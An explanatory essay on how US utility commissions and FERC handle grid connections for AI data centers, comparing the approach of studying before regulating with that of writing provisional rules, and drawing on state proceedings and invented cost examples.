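# Studying Before Regulating: Utility Commissions and the Rules for AI Data Centers

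## What utility commissions do and how they study a question before writing rules

A public utility commission is a state body that sets the prices and terms of monopoly electric utilities and approves their investments. In the past few years, the data centers that train and run AI models have brought these commissions unfamiliar work. The centers draw so much power that connecting one can require new lines, substations and power plants, and a commission usually has a say in whether the utility builds them and which customers pay. Commissioners can study the new demand before they write rules, write provisional rules at once, halt new connections for a time, or settle terms with one customer after another. In *Getting It Right Together*, Patel (2026) groups the views of Jehmal Hudson, a Virginia commissioner, under four questions: "who pays, who bears the risk, who decides, and when". The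 dispute over whether to study first is mostly about "when", though the answer affects the other three.

### Whom a commission regulates

State legislatures set up utility commissions because electric utilities had no competitors, according to RMI, an energy research group. Households could not buy power elsewhere, so the state controlled the price. Every state has a commission, though the name varies from public service commission to railroad commission. Governors appoint most commissioners, but voters elect them in ten states, according to Great Lakes Now's *The race for clean energy is local* (2024). The Federation of American Scientists' *The Affordability and Climate Agendas Run Through State Regulators* puts the utility spending that commissions oversee at $200 billion a year.

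A utility commission's main instrument is the tariff, the approved document that states a utility's prices and terms for a class of customers, such as households or heavy industry. To set one, the commission adds up the utility's reasonable costs, adds a return on the money its investors put in, and divides the total among the classes. That return gives utilities a reason to want large new customers, because serving them requires investing in new infrastructure. A cost shift, in which one group of customers pays a cost that another group caused, can occur when the commission divides the total.

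*The Hidden Regulators*, a report from New York University's research center CSMaP, stresses that commissions do not regulate data centers directly. They regulate the utilities that serve data centers, and influence data centers through the terms on which those utilities may sell them power. City-owned utilities and customer-owned cooperatives often fall outside a commission's control. *Building Resilient Foundations for Large Loads* (Eberle and Kadoch, 2026) points out that their decisions to connect large customers can still affect the regulated utility next door.

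The Federal Power Act of 1935 divides authority over electricity between the states and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent federal agency. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, meaning sales to a utility or other reseller. States regulate retail sales to final customers and approve new power plants. States and local authorities normally approve new transmission lines too, but Resources for the Future's *FERC 101* notes that FERC sets the rates that pay for those lines and so influences how many get built. Wholesale prices also affect retail bills.

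A single data center on a regulated utility's network typically goes through only the state process, according to Glosser (2026) in *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment*. A larger project that needs new high-voltage lines can require both state and federal processes. Texas is an exception because most of its grid is separate from the rest of the country's and FERC has little say over its rates. Elsewhere, the boundary between state and federal authority has been moving. In June 2026, FERC identified problems with large loads for the regional grid operators to address. One of its commissioners warned that the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to address them, Howland (2026) reported in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*.

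### Five kinds of authority

The NYU team interviewed commissioners and commission employees in 12 states and sorted their powers over data centers into five kinds: rulemaking, rate setting, permitting, planning and advising.

Rulemaking produces a general rule that binds every utility it covers. In September 2026 the Texas commission adopted standards for connecting large loads, meaning customers whose demand is big enough to need their own study or terms. DiGangi (2026) reported in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that the commission had dropped a non-refundable fee from its March proposal and given projects more time to meet their deadlines.

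Commissions set rates through tariffs. After the utility AEP Ohio adopted a tariff with substantial financial requirements for large loads, its queue of requests fell from about 30 gigawatts (GW) to 13. (One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) The figures come from *Virtual Roundtable for Utility Regulators* (2026), a summary of a discussion held by NARUC, the national association of state utility commissioners. The summary infers that more than half of the requests were not serious. That is probably right, although some serious customers may have gone to a state with easier terms.

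In permitting, a commission decides whether a utility may build. In many states, the utility must first obtain a certificate that a proposed plant serves "the public convenience and necessity". Louisiana's commission uses custom approvals for major projects and completed one in under nine months. Participants in the NARUC discussion attributed the speed to the customer's financing of the infrastructure, which reduced the risk to other ratepayers.

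Planning authority covers the long-range plans in which a utility forecasts demand and proposes ways to meet it. Virginia's commission told Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, to run extra versions of its plan, including two without new data centers. The difference between those two versions and the ordinary ones is an estimate of what the new data centers require.

Advising carries the least authority of the five. A North Dakota law requires a legislative study of large electricity users and gives the state's commission a seat on the study team, alongside utilities and the data center industry. The commission makes no decisions in that role, but legislators may later define its powers based on the team's report.

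### From staff report to court review

Commissions study questions on different schedules, and they skip, merge and repeat steps. A full sequence looks roughly like this.

A commission's study often begins with a staff report. The commission's engineers, accountants and lawyers spend a few weeks or months compiling what utilities have already filed. The report rarely contains new facts, and it mainly shows the commissioners which facts they lack.

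To get those facts, the commission can open an investigation, a formal proceeding that gathers evidence and views without yet setting a rule. Its basic tool is the data request, a written question that a utility must answer. In September 2025, after NorthWestern Energy had announced plans to serve large new customers, Montana's commission asked for the agreements and an explanation of how the plans would affect other customers. The utility responded just two weeks later and promised to seek approval for a large-load tariff before serving any new customer above 5 megawatts. Getting information from data center companies is harder. Eberle and Kadoch warn that a commission may need new legislation to compel answers from them, and that nondisclosure agreements between developers and utilities have become common.

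Investigations also include outside parties, such as industry groups and consumer advocates, that the commission admits as intervenors. In a contested case, which runs much like a trial, intervenors can demand documents and call their own expert witnesses. All but a handful of states fund a consumer advocate's office to do this work, according to E&E News' *Data center boom raises stakes for consumer advocates*. The commission therefore gets facts that an opposing party has tried to disprove, which are more useful than facts a utility has merely asserted. This stage often takes a year, and several months is fast.

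At a technical conference, experts and interested parties answer the regulator's questions in public. The conference takes a day or two, plus some weeks for written comments before and after. In written filings, each side can avoid addressing the other's points. That is harder at a conference, where an engineer who calls a forecast inflated has to explain why with the forecaster in the room.

Next the commission publishes a proposed rule and invites comments. These comments are more specific than earlier ones because companies now know what they would have to pay or disclose, and can say exactly how the draft would hurt them. They also know what to lobby against. In Texas, it took about six months to get from the proposal to the final rule. The commission publishes the final rule with its reasons, and can learn more once the rule is in force. The Ohio commission learned more about how many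 requests were real by charging for them than it could have learned by asking.

Anyone the rule harms can usually appeal, which commonly adds a year or more. Judges review whether the commission had the legal power to act and whether the evidence supports the result, but they do not gather new evidence. They mostly influence the earlier steps, since a commission that expects an appeal has good reason to build a careful record.

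The steps before any appeal take roughly one and a half to two and a half years in total. Pennsylvania used a shorter process. Its commission opened an inquiry into data centers in March 2025, with a hearing before all the commissioners, took comments, and issued a tentative order in November. In May 2026, fourteen months after opening the inquiry, it published a model tariff for loads above 50 megawatts, Energy Central reported. The model does not bind any utility.

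### Why data centers strain the sequence

Utility law developed around slow change. Maryland's public counsel, who represents the state's consumers, told E&E News that the system is "really not built for data centers" and assumes gradual growth spread evenly across customers. US electricity demand was nearly flat for about two decades before the current boom.

The forecasts now look very different. Wilson and Meyer (2025), in *Forecasting for Large Loads*, added up utilities' projections and found that peak demand would grow by 166 GW, or 20 percent, in the five years to 2030, with data centers accounting for roughly 55 percent of the increase. Walton (2026), in *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*, reported a forecast by the research firm BloombergNEF that total US data center demand will reach about 118 GW in 2030 and 207 GW in 2033.

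Actual consumption is rising much more slowly. The federal government's October 2026 figures, reported in Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026), show total use growing 2.2 percent this year and commercial use, which includes data centers, growing 3.7 percent. A 20 percent rise over five years would require nearly 4 percent a year nationwide. The comparison is rough, because consumption is measured over a year while the forecast is for peak demand, and much of the forecast growth falls late in the period. Still, most of the growth commissions are planning for has not happened yet, and some of it never will. The Texas interconnection queue held 474 GW in August 2026, more than half of U.S. peak demand by Wilson and Meyer's numbers. In February, when it held a little over 200 GW, commissioners at the NARUC discussion already agreed that much of it was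 not real.

One reason is that developers file the same project in several states and then choose among them. A commission studying its own state's queue cannot see the duplicates. Facts also become outdated during the study. In January 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, projected that summer peak demand would grow by 224 GW over ten years. Its previous annual assessment had projected 132 GW, as POWER's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources* reported. A commission that had spent 2025 studying the earlier projection would have finished with a badly outdated figure. Even the new projection relied on data from mid-2025.

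The timelines also don't match. Utilities revise their long-range plans every two or three years, while data center developers want power within nine months to two years. Power plants take even longer to come online. In *Testimony of James B. Robb* (Robb, 2026), NERC's chief executive told Congress that the median time between a plant's agreement to connect and its first commercial operation is about 33 months. Customers pay for lines and plants over several decades, far longer than anyone can forecast the AI industry's needs.

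That last gap creates the risk of a stranded cost, the cost of equipment that no longer earns enough to pay for itself. Suppose a utility spends $400 million on lines and a substation for one data center, to be paid off in equal parts over 40 years, with investors earning 7 percent a year on the unpaid balance. (The numbers are invented, and the arithmetic leaves out taxes.) If the data center never opens, the utility still needs $10 million toward the original cost and $28 million for its investors in the first year. If the commission lets it collect that $38 million from its 500,000 other customers, each pays $76 that year for unused equipment. If the data center opened but left after ten years, $300 million would still be unpaid. If it never opened but the commission had required the developer to post $300 million as security before construction, each customer would pay $19 in the first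 year. An Idaho law that was due to take effect in July 2026 requires this kind of security for new loads above 50 megawatts.

A new customer can also benefit the utility's other customers. If the utility has spare capacity, it can spread its fixed costs over more sales, as the law firm Latham & Watkins' *The Rise in Data Centers and Energy Bills* (2026) explains. Delaying or refusing such a customer therefore does harm too, so a commission needs to know whether a new customer would help or hurt the others.

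A commission often depends on the utility for its facts. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), from Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, argues that assigning a cost to one consumer is imprecise and depends on debatable readings of the utility's accounts, and that confidential contracts hide utilities' deals with data centers from scrutiny. This dependence creates a risk of capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to serve the companies it regulates. Bribes and job offers are the familiar means, but a company can also control the facts the regulator relies on or flood it with information, which is known as information capture. A longer study does not solve this problem if the same company supplies the facts throughout.

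The delay itself also needs a name. Lag, as used here, is the time between the arrival of a new use of the grid and a rule that governs it. (Utility lawyers use "regulatory lag" for something else, the delay between a change in a utility's costs and a change in its rates.)

### Three tests

Three questions make it possible to compare commissions that studied first with those that did not.

To tell whether a commission used a study's findings in its rule, one has to compare the findings with the final text and look for provisions that would be missing without them. A commission's change of mind proves little by itself. When the Texas commission dropped its non-refundable fee, commenters may have shown that the fee would do damage, or developers may have pushed hard enough to get rid of it. Only the commission's reasons and the evidence for them can show which happened.

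One test of a rule is whether it came before most of the commitments that regulators wanted it to govern. Signed contracts and money already spent on equipment are better measures of those commitments than requests in a queue, many of which are speculative. A good rule can fail this test completely if existing customers keep their old terms.

It takes longest to learn whether a rule lasted without costly failure or reversal. Survival is also imperfect evidence of quality, because a bad rule can last for years if it suits the companies it governs. It is too early to apply this test to data centers. The NARUC participants noted that no state has yet seen a large-load contract run its full term, which they took to be 10 to 15 years. Electricity restructuring, rooftop solar and cryptocurrency mining have longer records, so they are better evidence on this question than anything commissions have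 done about AI so far.

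## The case for studying first

Commissioners who study large loads before writing binding rules usually say that they are acting early. Washington State's Utilities and Transportation Commission (UTC) opened an investigation in April 2026, before its regulated utilities had seen much of the growth under way elsewhere. According to Washington UTC's *UTC to host technical conference on large energy loads on April 27* (2026), "taking proactive steps" would help the commission balance economic development with protecting customers. Utility Dive reported a similar statement from Steve DeFrank, the chairman of Pennsylvania's commission, who said after more than a year of hearings and comments that his commission "chose to lead". These statements reflect the view that mistakes in this field last a long time, so it is usually worth taking a year to avoid one.

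### Why a mistake would last

Customers pay for grid equipment over decades, so if a data center leaves early, they may have to keep paying for equipment built to serve it. Maryland's consumer advocate warned legislators of this in 2025. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) quotes the warning and adds that it also describes New Mexico's policies. A commission can replace bad terms a year later, but by then the utility may have built a substation because of them.

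The terms are also hard to get right because there are so many. The bill that Maryland's consumer advocate supported would have covered data centers above 2.5 megawatts (MW). It would have required contracts lasting 20 years beyond a start-up period of up to four years, payment for at least 90 percent of the contracted capacity, and collateral worth half of the minimum charges for the whole term. The bill died in committee. In 2026 Maryland's legislators considered bills with a threshold of 25 MW, and Pennsylvania's commission settled on 50 MW. The thresholds differ partly because the rules do different things, but the range also suggests that nobody has yet worked out what the threshold should be.

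A wrong rule also gives some people a reason to keep it. If a commission requires too little collateral, developers sign contracts on those terms and borrow against them. When the commission tries to raise the requirement, those developers can intervene in the case and argue that they invested in good faith. The usual compromise is to grandfather existing customers under the old terms, so the correction applies only to new ones. The damage from an overly strict rule is harder to notice, because the customers it deters build in another state and never file a complaint. The industry stresses the danger of strict rules. In findings published by the Washington Department of Revenue (2025), the data center members of a state workgroup warned against policies that "overcorrect for risks to other ratepayers".

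Developers can organize before a rule exists, though. The Utah Public Service Commission's docket list shows that two data center developers, Edged and Tract, asked to join the state's proceeding on large loads in late 2024. That was more than a year before Utah had a rule on large-load contracts. Studying first may keep investors from organizing around a bad rule, but many of the same companies will take part in the study.

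A record of evidence also helps a rule survive an appeal. State law generally forbids utilities to discriminate unduly between customers, so a developer who faces special terms can argue that a factory drawing the same power should face them too. To win, the commission needs evidence that data centers impose different costs or risks. The New York Public Service Commission, for example, wrote in its *Order Instituting Proceeding and Soliciting Comments* (2026) that data centers often create fewer economic opportunities and jobs than other strategic industries. That may be true, but a rule that charged data centers more for that reason would be hard to defend if the commission had never gathered the employment figures.

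This benefit comes only with a binding rule. Washington plans a policy statement and Pennsylvania has adopted a model tariff, and developers would have little to appeal in either. When a utility later proposes terms based on one of these documents, the commission will need evidence for that case as well.

### What a year of study is worth

Economists have studied this kind of choice for a long time. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that when nobody can reverse a decision and better information is on its way, holding off has a value of its own, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. A simple version of the calculation for a commission is:

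value of waiting = (p₁ − p₀) × L × (1 − r) − c × T

Here p₀ is the probability that a rule written today is right, p₁ is the probability that a rule written after the study is right, L is the cost of a wrong rule, and r is the share of that cost a later amendment can undo. Waiting costs c per month, and the study takes T months.

In an invented example, a rule written today has a 0.60 probability of being right, and a year's study raises that to 0.85. A wrong rule costs $500 million, and no amendment can recover any of that. The study cuts the expected loss from 0.40 × 500 = $200 million to 0.15 × 500 = $75 million, so it is worth $125 million. If waiting costs $10 million a month, the year's delay costs $120 million, and studying first has an expected net benefit of $5 million.

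That margin is thin: with these numbers, waiting loses money whenever later amendment can undo more than 4 percent of the harm. If amendment can undo 60 percent, a wrong rule costs $200 million and the study is worth only 0.25 × $200 million = $50 million, while waiting still costs $120 million. The case for a long study therefore depends heavily on mistakes being lasting, and someone who thinks commissions can readily correct their rules has little reason to accept that case.

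The cost of waiting matters just as much. In a state with few large customers in line, it might be $1 million a month, or $12 million for the year. The study would then pay for itself even if amending the rules later could undo 60 percent of the harm.

A shorter study may also do better than a long one. Suppose commissioners learn most in the early months, so that four months of study raise the probability from 0.60 to 0.75. If amending a bad rule later would undo none of its harm and waiting costs $10 million a month, the study is worth $75 million and costs $40 million. The net gain is $35 million, seven times the gain from a full year of study.

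No commission knows its own p₀, and real rules are rarely entirely right or wrong. In practice, the formula is most useful for finding the source of a disagreement. Two people who disagree about whether to study first probably disagree about r or c.

### Five commissions that chose to study

Washington fits the argument best. Most of its data centers are in the territories of public utility districts, which the commission does not regulate, as participants in the NARUC roundtable noted. The utilities it does regulate have few large customers so far, so waiting does little harm. In April the commission gave itself six to eight months, which points to a result between October and December 2026. It began with a one-day technical conference on April 27. Washington UTC's *Hybrid Technical Conference re Emerging Large Loads on Electric Utilities* (2026) says the commissioners did not plan to attend,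 though a recording would go into the docket. Their absence would lose some of the benefit of having experts answer regulators in person. Washington UTC's *Public invited to join UTC workshop on emerging large electric loads* announced a second meeting for August 12, on rates, cost sharing, connection terms, flexible use of power and customer protections.

The process is meant to end in a policy statement, which is only advisory under Washington law. Renewable Northwest (2026), a clean energy group, called the proceeding "well-timed". Others in the state had wanted firmer rules. The Washington Department of Revenue's *Draft Recommendations for Data Center Workgroup's Consideration* (2025) proposed requiring the commission to develop model tariffs or contracts that would include a size threshold and make new large loads pay the direct costs of their connection. A bill on large energy users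 failed in the legislature.

New York has more at stake. When its commission opened case 26-E-0045 on February 12, 2026, the state grid operator's queue held 11.9 GW of future large loads, and more than 8.3 GW of new load had joined it in 2025. The commission wants to modernize connections, make data centers pay the costs they impose, keep the grid reliable and find ways for large loads to lower everyone's rates. It asked the public eight questions, including how to verify a forecast before planners rely on it, how to divide costs, and whether data centers could supply waste heat to nearby buildings.

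Comments closed in April and replies in May. Staff must hold a technical conference before December 31, 2026, and publish a whitepaper with recommendations by February 12, 2027, though the commission's secretary can extend both deadlines. The public can then comment on the whitepaper. If staff use the whole year, a binding rule is unlikely before spring 2027. New York has some protection in the meantime, because its regulations already require new customers to pay for installing the facilities they need. That makes waiting less risky, though the commission doubts that the existing approach is enough for data centers.

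New Mexico's commission mostly studied other states. Its 68-page survey, which changes no rules, describes what regulators do when a utility builds for a large customer who never arrives or leaves early. It covers exit fees, customer contributions to construction costs, and securitization, which spreads a stranded cost over many years through low-interest bonds. It also covers ways to prevent the problem, such as mandatory registration of large loads and checks on whether a customer's demand is growing as promised. The commission concluded that the new large-load tariffs are the "most potent" tool now available.

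This kind of study is inexpensive, but New Mexico could compare tariffs only because other states had already adopted them. If every commission had studied first, there would have been very little to survey. A single state can reasonably let others experiment, but studying first doesn't work as advice to all fifty.

Utah already has a rule on large-load contracts in force and is studying whether to add a flexible tariff, with terms for customers who can cut or shift their demand when the grid is short of power. The proceeding began in August 2024, when the state's Division of Public Utilities asked for an investigation of how the utility Rocky Mountain Power charges large customers for extending its lines. The commission set the investigation aside a year later while it wrote the contract rule, and companies have been submitting contracts for approval since early 2026.

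In its *Notice of Comment Period* (2026), issued on April 28, the Utah Public Service Commission declined to give guidance on that tariff yet. It first wanted to finish a survey of other states, review more contracts and decide whether to amend the new rule, all of which it expected to do before the end of 2026. It wrote that the contracts had already provided "essential context and information". It also invited amendments to the rule, including ones it had previously rejected. Utah's commissioners are therefore learning from real agreements, which are more informative than forecasts, but customers are signing those agreements before the commission has decided what a good tariff would contain.

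Pennsylvania has already completed one full study, the inquiry that ended in its optional model tariff of May 2026. The commissioners voted 5-0 to open it in March 2025 (Pennsylvania PUC, *PUC Launches Review of Grid Impacts from Data Center Growth*, 2025) but split 3-2 over the draft that November (Pennsylvania PUC, *PUC Advances Plan to Balance Data Center Growth and Consumer Protection*, 2025). The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, welcomed the tariff's central principle that a large customer should pay up front for any upgrade that would not happen without that customer (EDF, *Pennsylvania regulators move to protect utility customers from data center costs*, 2026). EDF also warned that working out who triggered an upgrade will not always be simple.

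In September 2026 the commission released a study that found a serious risk to consumers if demand outpaces supply, according to *Pa. statewide energy regulator warns of power outages due to data centers* (Partsch, 2026). It also voted 5-0 to have its staff draft clearer rules on which customers lose power first in an emergency, and to hold a technical conference in the fall on who should pay the costs of large computing loads. *Public Utility Commission Moves to Address Data Center Impacts* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that in July PJM, the grid operator for Pennsylvania and much of the surrounding region, had identified a shortfall of 6,831 MW for 2028–29. A second motion began a review of how utility profits affect rates, according to WHYY's *Pa.'s utility commission to review data centers', utility profits' impact on rates* (2026).

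Four months after the commission published a model for how large customers should pay, it was asking the same question again. It may have had good reasons, since the shortfall was new and EDF had pointed out how hard it is to divide costs. But the Pennsylvania Office of Consumer Advocate had lost patience. In comments on whether to write regulations for connecting large loads, it urged the commission to act "appropriately and soon". In November, almost twenty months after the first vote, it challenged the utility PPL in a complaint that seeks binding rules to make data centers cover grid upgrades (Keith, 2026, *PA consumer advocate challenges PPL over data center costs*).

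### What the argument takes for granted

The case for studying first assumes that study makes the rule more accurate, which might not be true. California's commission held a long inquiry in the 1990s before the state adopted an electricity market that failed within a few years. Much depends on whether a study gives the commission new facts. A commission that only collects comments will mostly learn what each party wants it to believe. Pennsylvania has an advantage because a state budget law requires PJM to share forecasting information and lets the commission ask to see the contracts behind a forecast, the Altoona Mirror (2026) reported.

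In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues make a similar argument about AI policy in general. They argue that scientific understanding should inform policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. Among other things, they want companies to test models before release and disclose more about their safety practices, and they want legal protection for outside researchers who examine the models in good faith. They do not ask governments to wait for certainty. A utility commission could similarly require developers to disclose their contracts and duplicate requests immediately, but wait until after the study to set payment terms. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell object that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks, and that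 the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

The argument also assumes that utilities won't sign too many contracts before the study ends. This is the weakest part of the logic borrowed from Arrow and Fisher, whose result supports delaying irreversible steps, in this case building power lines and plants. If utilities keep signing contracts during the study, the commission delays only the rule. In the invented example, suppose developers sign half of the contracts during the study year, on old terms as harmful as a wrong rule. Those contracts would cost $250 million, while even a study that guaranteed the right rule would be worth only $200 million, so the commission should have acted at once. Maryland's consumer advocate reached the same conclusion because grid equipment lasts so long, and argued for passing a strict law in 2025.

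Finally, the facts have to stay current long enough for the commission to use them, and for rooftop solar they did not, because panel prices were falling. If a study raises the probability of a right rule to 0.85 but market changes lower it to 0.75 before the rule takes effect, the year of study in the example is worth $75 million and still costs $120 million. New York's staff may publish their whitepaper nine months after the last comments that inform it, and federal policy has already changed in that time. When the commission opened its case in February, it noted that FERC had not acted on a proposal to take authority over connecting large loads to the transmission system. By June, FERC was telling regional grid operators which large-load problems to address.

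## The case for writing provisional rules now and correcting them

While a commission studies large loads, utilities keep signing contracts on the old terms. People who favor provisional rules therefore want regulators to adopt a rule now, say openly that it rests on incomplete knowledge, and revise it as results come in. Even a flawed rule is worth adopting if it is better than the terms developers would otherwise get, which many utilities wrote with ordinary factories in mind.

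An invented example shows how low that bar is. Suppose a utility signs two data center contracts a month, and each one signed on the old terms exposes other customers to $20 million in possible costs. One commission studies for 18 months and then adopts a perfect rule. By then the utility has signed 36 contracts, with a total exposure of $720 million. A second commission adopts a crude rule after four months, which cuts the exposure to $12 million a contract, and replaces it with the same perfect rule in month 18. Its total is 8 × $20 million + 28 × $12 million = $496 million. The crude rule left more than half of the problem in place and still saved customers $224 million. (The earlier value-of-waiting example was less kind to early rules, partly because it treated a rule as either right or wrong.)

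A rule in force can also reveal facts that a hearing can't. A developer with a speculative project has no reason to admit it to a commission, but may well drop the project when the utility asks for a large deposit. That is how Ohio found out that much of AEP Ohio's queue probably wasn't serious. Developers respond to a deposit requirement within months, but a commission may need a decade to find out whether a rule about who pays for a power plant works.

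Amending a rule later can also cause fewer problems than delaying it. A commission that amends a rule can reopen only the terms that failed, and the parties argue about real bills. If it delays the whole rule, customers go without even the protections that hardly anyone disputes. For example, few people argue that households should pay for a line that serves a single data center. A commission could settle that point in a couple of months and keep studying the harder ones.

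Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell make a parallel argument about AI. They point out that the evidence governments see is skewed because AI companies choose much of what they disclose and some harms are easier to measure than others. They propose regulating process first, by requiring developers to register their models, assess the risks and report incidents. These requirements take little prior evidence and produce more of it. Rules that make data center developers disclose duplicate requests work the same way. The argument is weaker for rules that set prices, since a wrong price can do much more damage than a badly designed reporting rule.

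### FERC's orders in place of a rulemaking

The largest test of this approach is federal. On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider a national rule for connecting large loads to the transmission system. The secretary can propose rules, but FERC decides what to do with them. Wright's proposal, in docket RM26-4, was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which sets out ideas before a draft rule exists. It would have covered loads above 20 MW. According to National Law Review, it proposed that FERC assert authority over all connections of large loads to the transmission facilities it regulates. This was a big claim of federal authority because states had long overseen data centers as retail customers.

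State regulators in the territory of MISO, the grid operator for a region stretching from the Upper Midwest to Louisiana, soon asked for more time. FERC (2025) gave everyone until November 21 to file first comments. FERC says its staff reviewed more than 3,500 pages of comments. Holland & Knight's *FERC To Act On Large-Load Interconnection Docket In June* (2026) reported that on April 16, 2026, the commission promised to act by the end of June. The commission agreed with Wright that there was an "urgent need for thoughtful reforms".

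*FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (Wilson and Li, 2026) reports that many people expected FERC to propose a rule. Instead, on June 18, FERC issued six show-cause orders, one to each regional grid operator it regulates. A show-cause order tells a regulated body to justify its existing terms or propose new ones by a deadline. The six operators and their members serve nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity load.

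The orders rest on section 206 of the Federal Power Act, which lets FERC replace terms that it finds unjust or unreasonable. FERC made a preliminary finding that each operator's tariff appeared to fail that standard. Each operator, along with the companies that own its transmission lines, then had 60 days to defend the tariff or explain how to fix it. If the answers were poor, FERC could write the terms itself. Howland reported that Commissioner David LaCerte called this prospect "a statement of duty".

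FERC said it avoided a single rule because the six operators differ too much in market design, geography, membership and progress so far. For example, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which covers much of the Great Plains, already had a process for large loads. New England had seen few data center proposals, while data center capacity in MISO's region had grown 43 percent a year since 2020. Wilson and Li suggest that states would also find it harder to legally challenge separate orders to bodies that FERC already regulates than a broad national rule.

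FERC also had working examples to copy. Its definition of a large load, a new customer of at least 50 MW connected at more than 69 kilovolts, comes from SPP's tariff. Its definition of a co-located load, a data center connected on a power plant's side of the grid connection, comes from an earlier case about PJM. This is good evidence for acting early, since the first regions to write terms gave FERC text it could use elsewhere.

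FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the order for California, shows what the commission wanted. The grid operator had to address five matters:

- how a large load applies for service, how the operator studies the request, and what the customer must do once connected
- how much the necessary grid upgrades cost, and a standard agreement that protects other customers from paying for them
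- terms for data centers that share a site with a power plant
- new kinds of service for customers willing to limit their use of the grid
- a way to study power plants together with the nearby large loads they would serve

It also had to report within 30 days how the region would find enough generation. Wilson and Li add that the orders pushed most operators toward 60- to 90-day studies and financial commitments that grow as a project advances. California's utility commission had argued that the state was better placed to handle all this.

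The orders were closer to provisional judgments with a deadline than to provisional rules. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out that they did not change any tariff. FERC also told California's operator to minimize disruption to existing deals and to allow reasonable time for agreements that were nearly complete when the new terms were filed. That is fair to developers who negotiated in good faith, but it also gave everyone else several months to get a deal close to signing.

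### What the grid operators filed

FERC had said it would not "reflexively" grant extensions of the 60-day deadline, but all six operators asked for more time, according to Mardhani in *Show Cause, Show Later*. PJM and MISO had most of the large loads that Mardhani's firm considered likely to be built, and neither had finished rules. Gayed (2026) reports in *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, an investment newsletter, that FERC moved the deadline to November 16 for five operators and November 20 for SPP. All six then proposed new terms between November 13 and 19.

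Several of the proposals would make speculative requests more expensive. MISO would charge a non-refundable $250,000 application fee and make customers pay for upgrades even if they never build. SPP would cap the region's share of an upgrade's cost at $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less.

The operators also want to offer cheaper or faster service to customers who accept interruptions. These customers would have to cut their use when the local price of power passes a trigger, which Gayed puts at $25 per megawatt-hour in SPP, $100 in MISO, $200 in New York and $250 in New England. Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026) adds that New England's price passes $250 in only about 1 percent of hours, or roughly 88 a year. The triggers differ tenfold partly because the markets differ, but the spread also suggests that nobody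 knows the right number. If FERC accepts all four, it can compare them, which a single national rule would not allow.

PJM's plan is the most ambitious. It would study new power plants and large loads together and cut the time from two years to one, according to PJM. States would get clearer figures on the grid costs that data centers cause, so they could bill the data centers for those costs. Customers on the faster services would have to reduce their power use within five minutes of being told to. Gayed reports that a customer who failed to do so once would be suspended for 120 days, and one who failed twice would lose the service.

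FERC had already rejected most of an earlier PJM plan on October 9, including an interim service and rules for large loads to bring their own new generating capacity, Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. PJM filed the new plan 38 days later, with a different version of interim service. In the separate case on co-located loads, FERC accepted PJM's proposal to let a customer offset no more than 50 MW of demand with its own generation when PJM calculates transmission charges, according to National Law Review. A rule can evidently be corrected quickly while it is still a proposal and nobody has invested under it.

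The new plan has critics too. Miller (2026), speaking for corporate energy buyers in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argues that it would slow both new power plants and customer connections. PJM predicts the opposite. A trial would settle this, but Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fast Energization* (2026) reports that the process would start in late 2027 and that the first projects would finish it in 2029. Howland (2026), in *Clean energy groups, states oppose MISO's large load-generation study plan*, reports that states and clean energy groups in MISO's region objected to a separate fast-track process for large loads that come with generation, saying it lacked protections for ratepayers and favored utilities that own power plants over independent producers.

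PJM has asked for a ruling within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027. New England's process would start that June. The first new terms from these filings may therefore arrive about 20 months after Wright's request, and PJM's about two years after it. FERC skipped the rulemaking and still took about as long as a full state proceeding. This may well have been faster than a national rule and the lawsuits that would have followed, but it is weak evidence that provisional rules save time. FERC left the old terms in place in the meantime.

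### Texas softens its draft

Texas started with a statute, Senate Bill 6, which the governor signed in June 2025. It directed the state's utility commission to write standards for connecting loads of 75 MW or more, set a minimum study fee of $100,000, and required developers to disclose any similar requests that might lead them to drop the one they were filing. The commission proposed its standards in March 2026 and adopted them on September 18. The adopted version left out the non-refundable interconnection fee and gave projects more time to start drawing power.

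Developers would want both changes, so the direction of the changes can't show whether the commission learned from the comments or gave in to them. A more useful question is whether developers knew something the commission didn't, and whether other evidence supports their claims.

The developers were probably right about the deadlines. They know when their transformers and turbines will arrive, and commissioners mostly don't. The nearly three-year wait for a typical new power plant also supports their objections. A deadline that a serious project can't meet screens out the wrong projects. The commission seems to have learned from the objections when it changed the deadlines, and it might not have received such specific ones without publishing a specific draft.

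Removing the fee is harder to defend as a lesson learned. The Texas queue more than doubled between February and August 2026. DiGangi notes that in August Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on new data center connections while the state audited that queue. The evidence that arrived during the comment period therefore supported more screening, but the commission reduced screening by removing the fee. Ohio's experience also supported more screening, and two months later MISO and New England both proposed non-refundable fees of their own.

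The commission's decision to drop the non-refundable fee can be defended. The fee would have taken money from serious projects too, and the amount in the draft may have been wrong even if the idea was sound. The $100,000 study fee in the 2025 law also remained, though that sum means little to a company planning to spend billions. The commission still seems more likely to have yielded to pressure than to have learned that the fee was a mistake, but I would not put the odds much above two to one.

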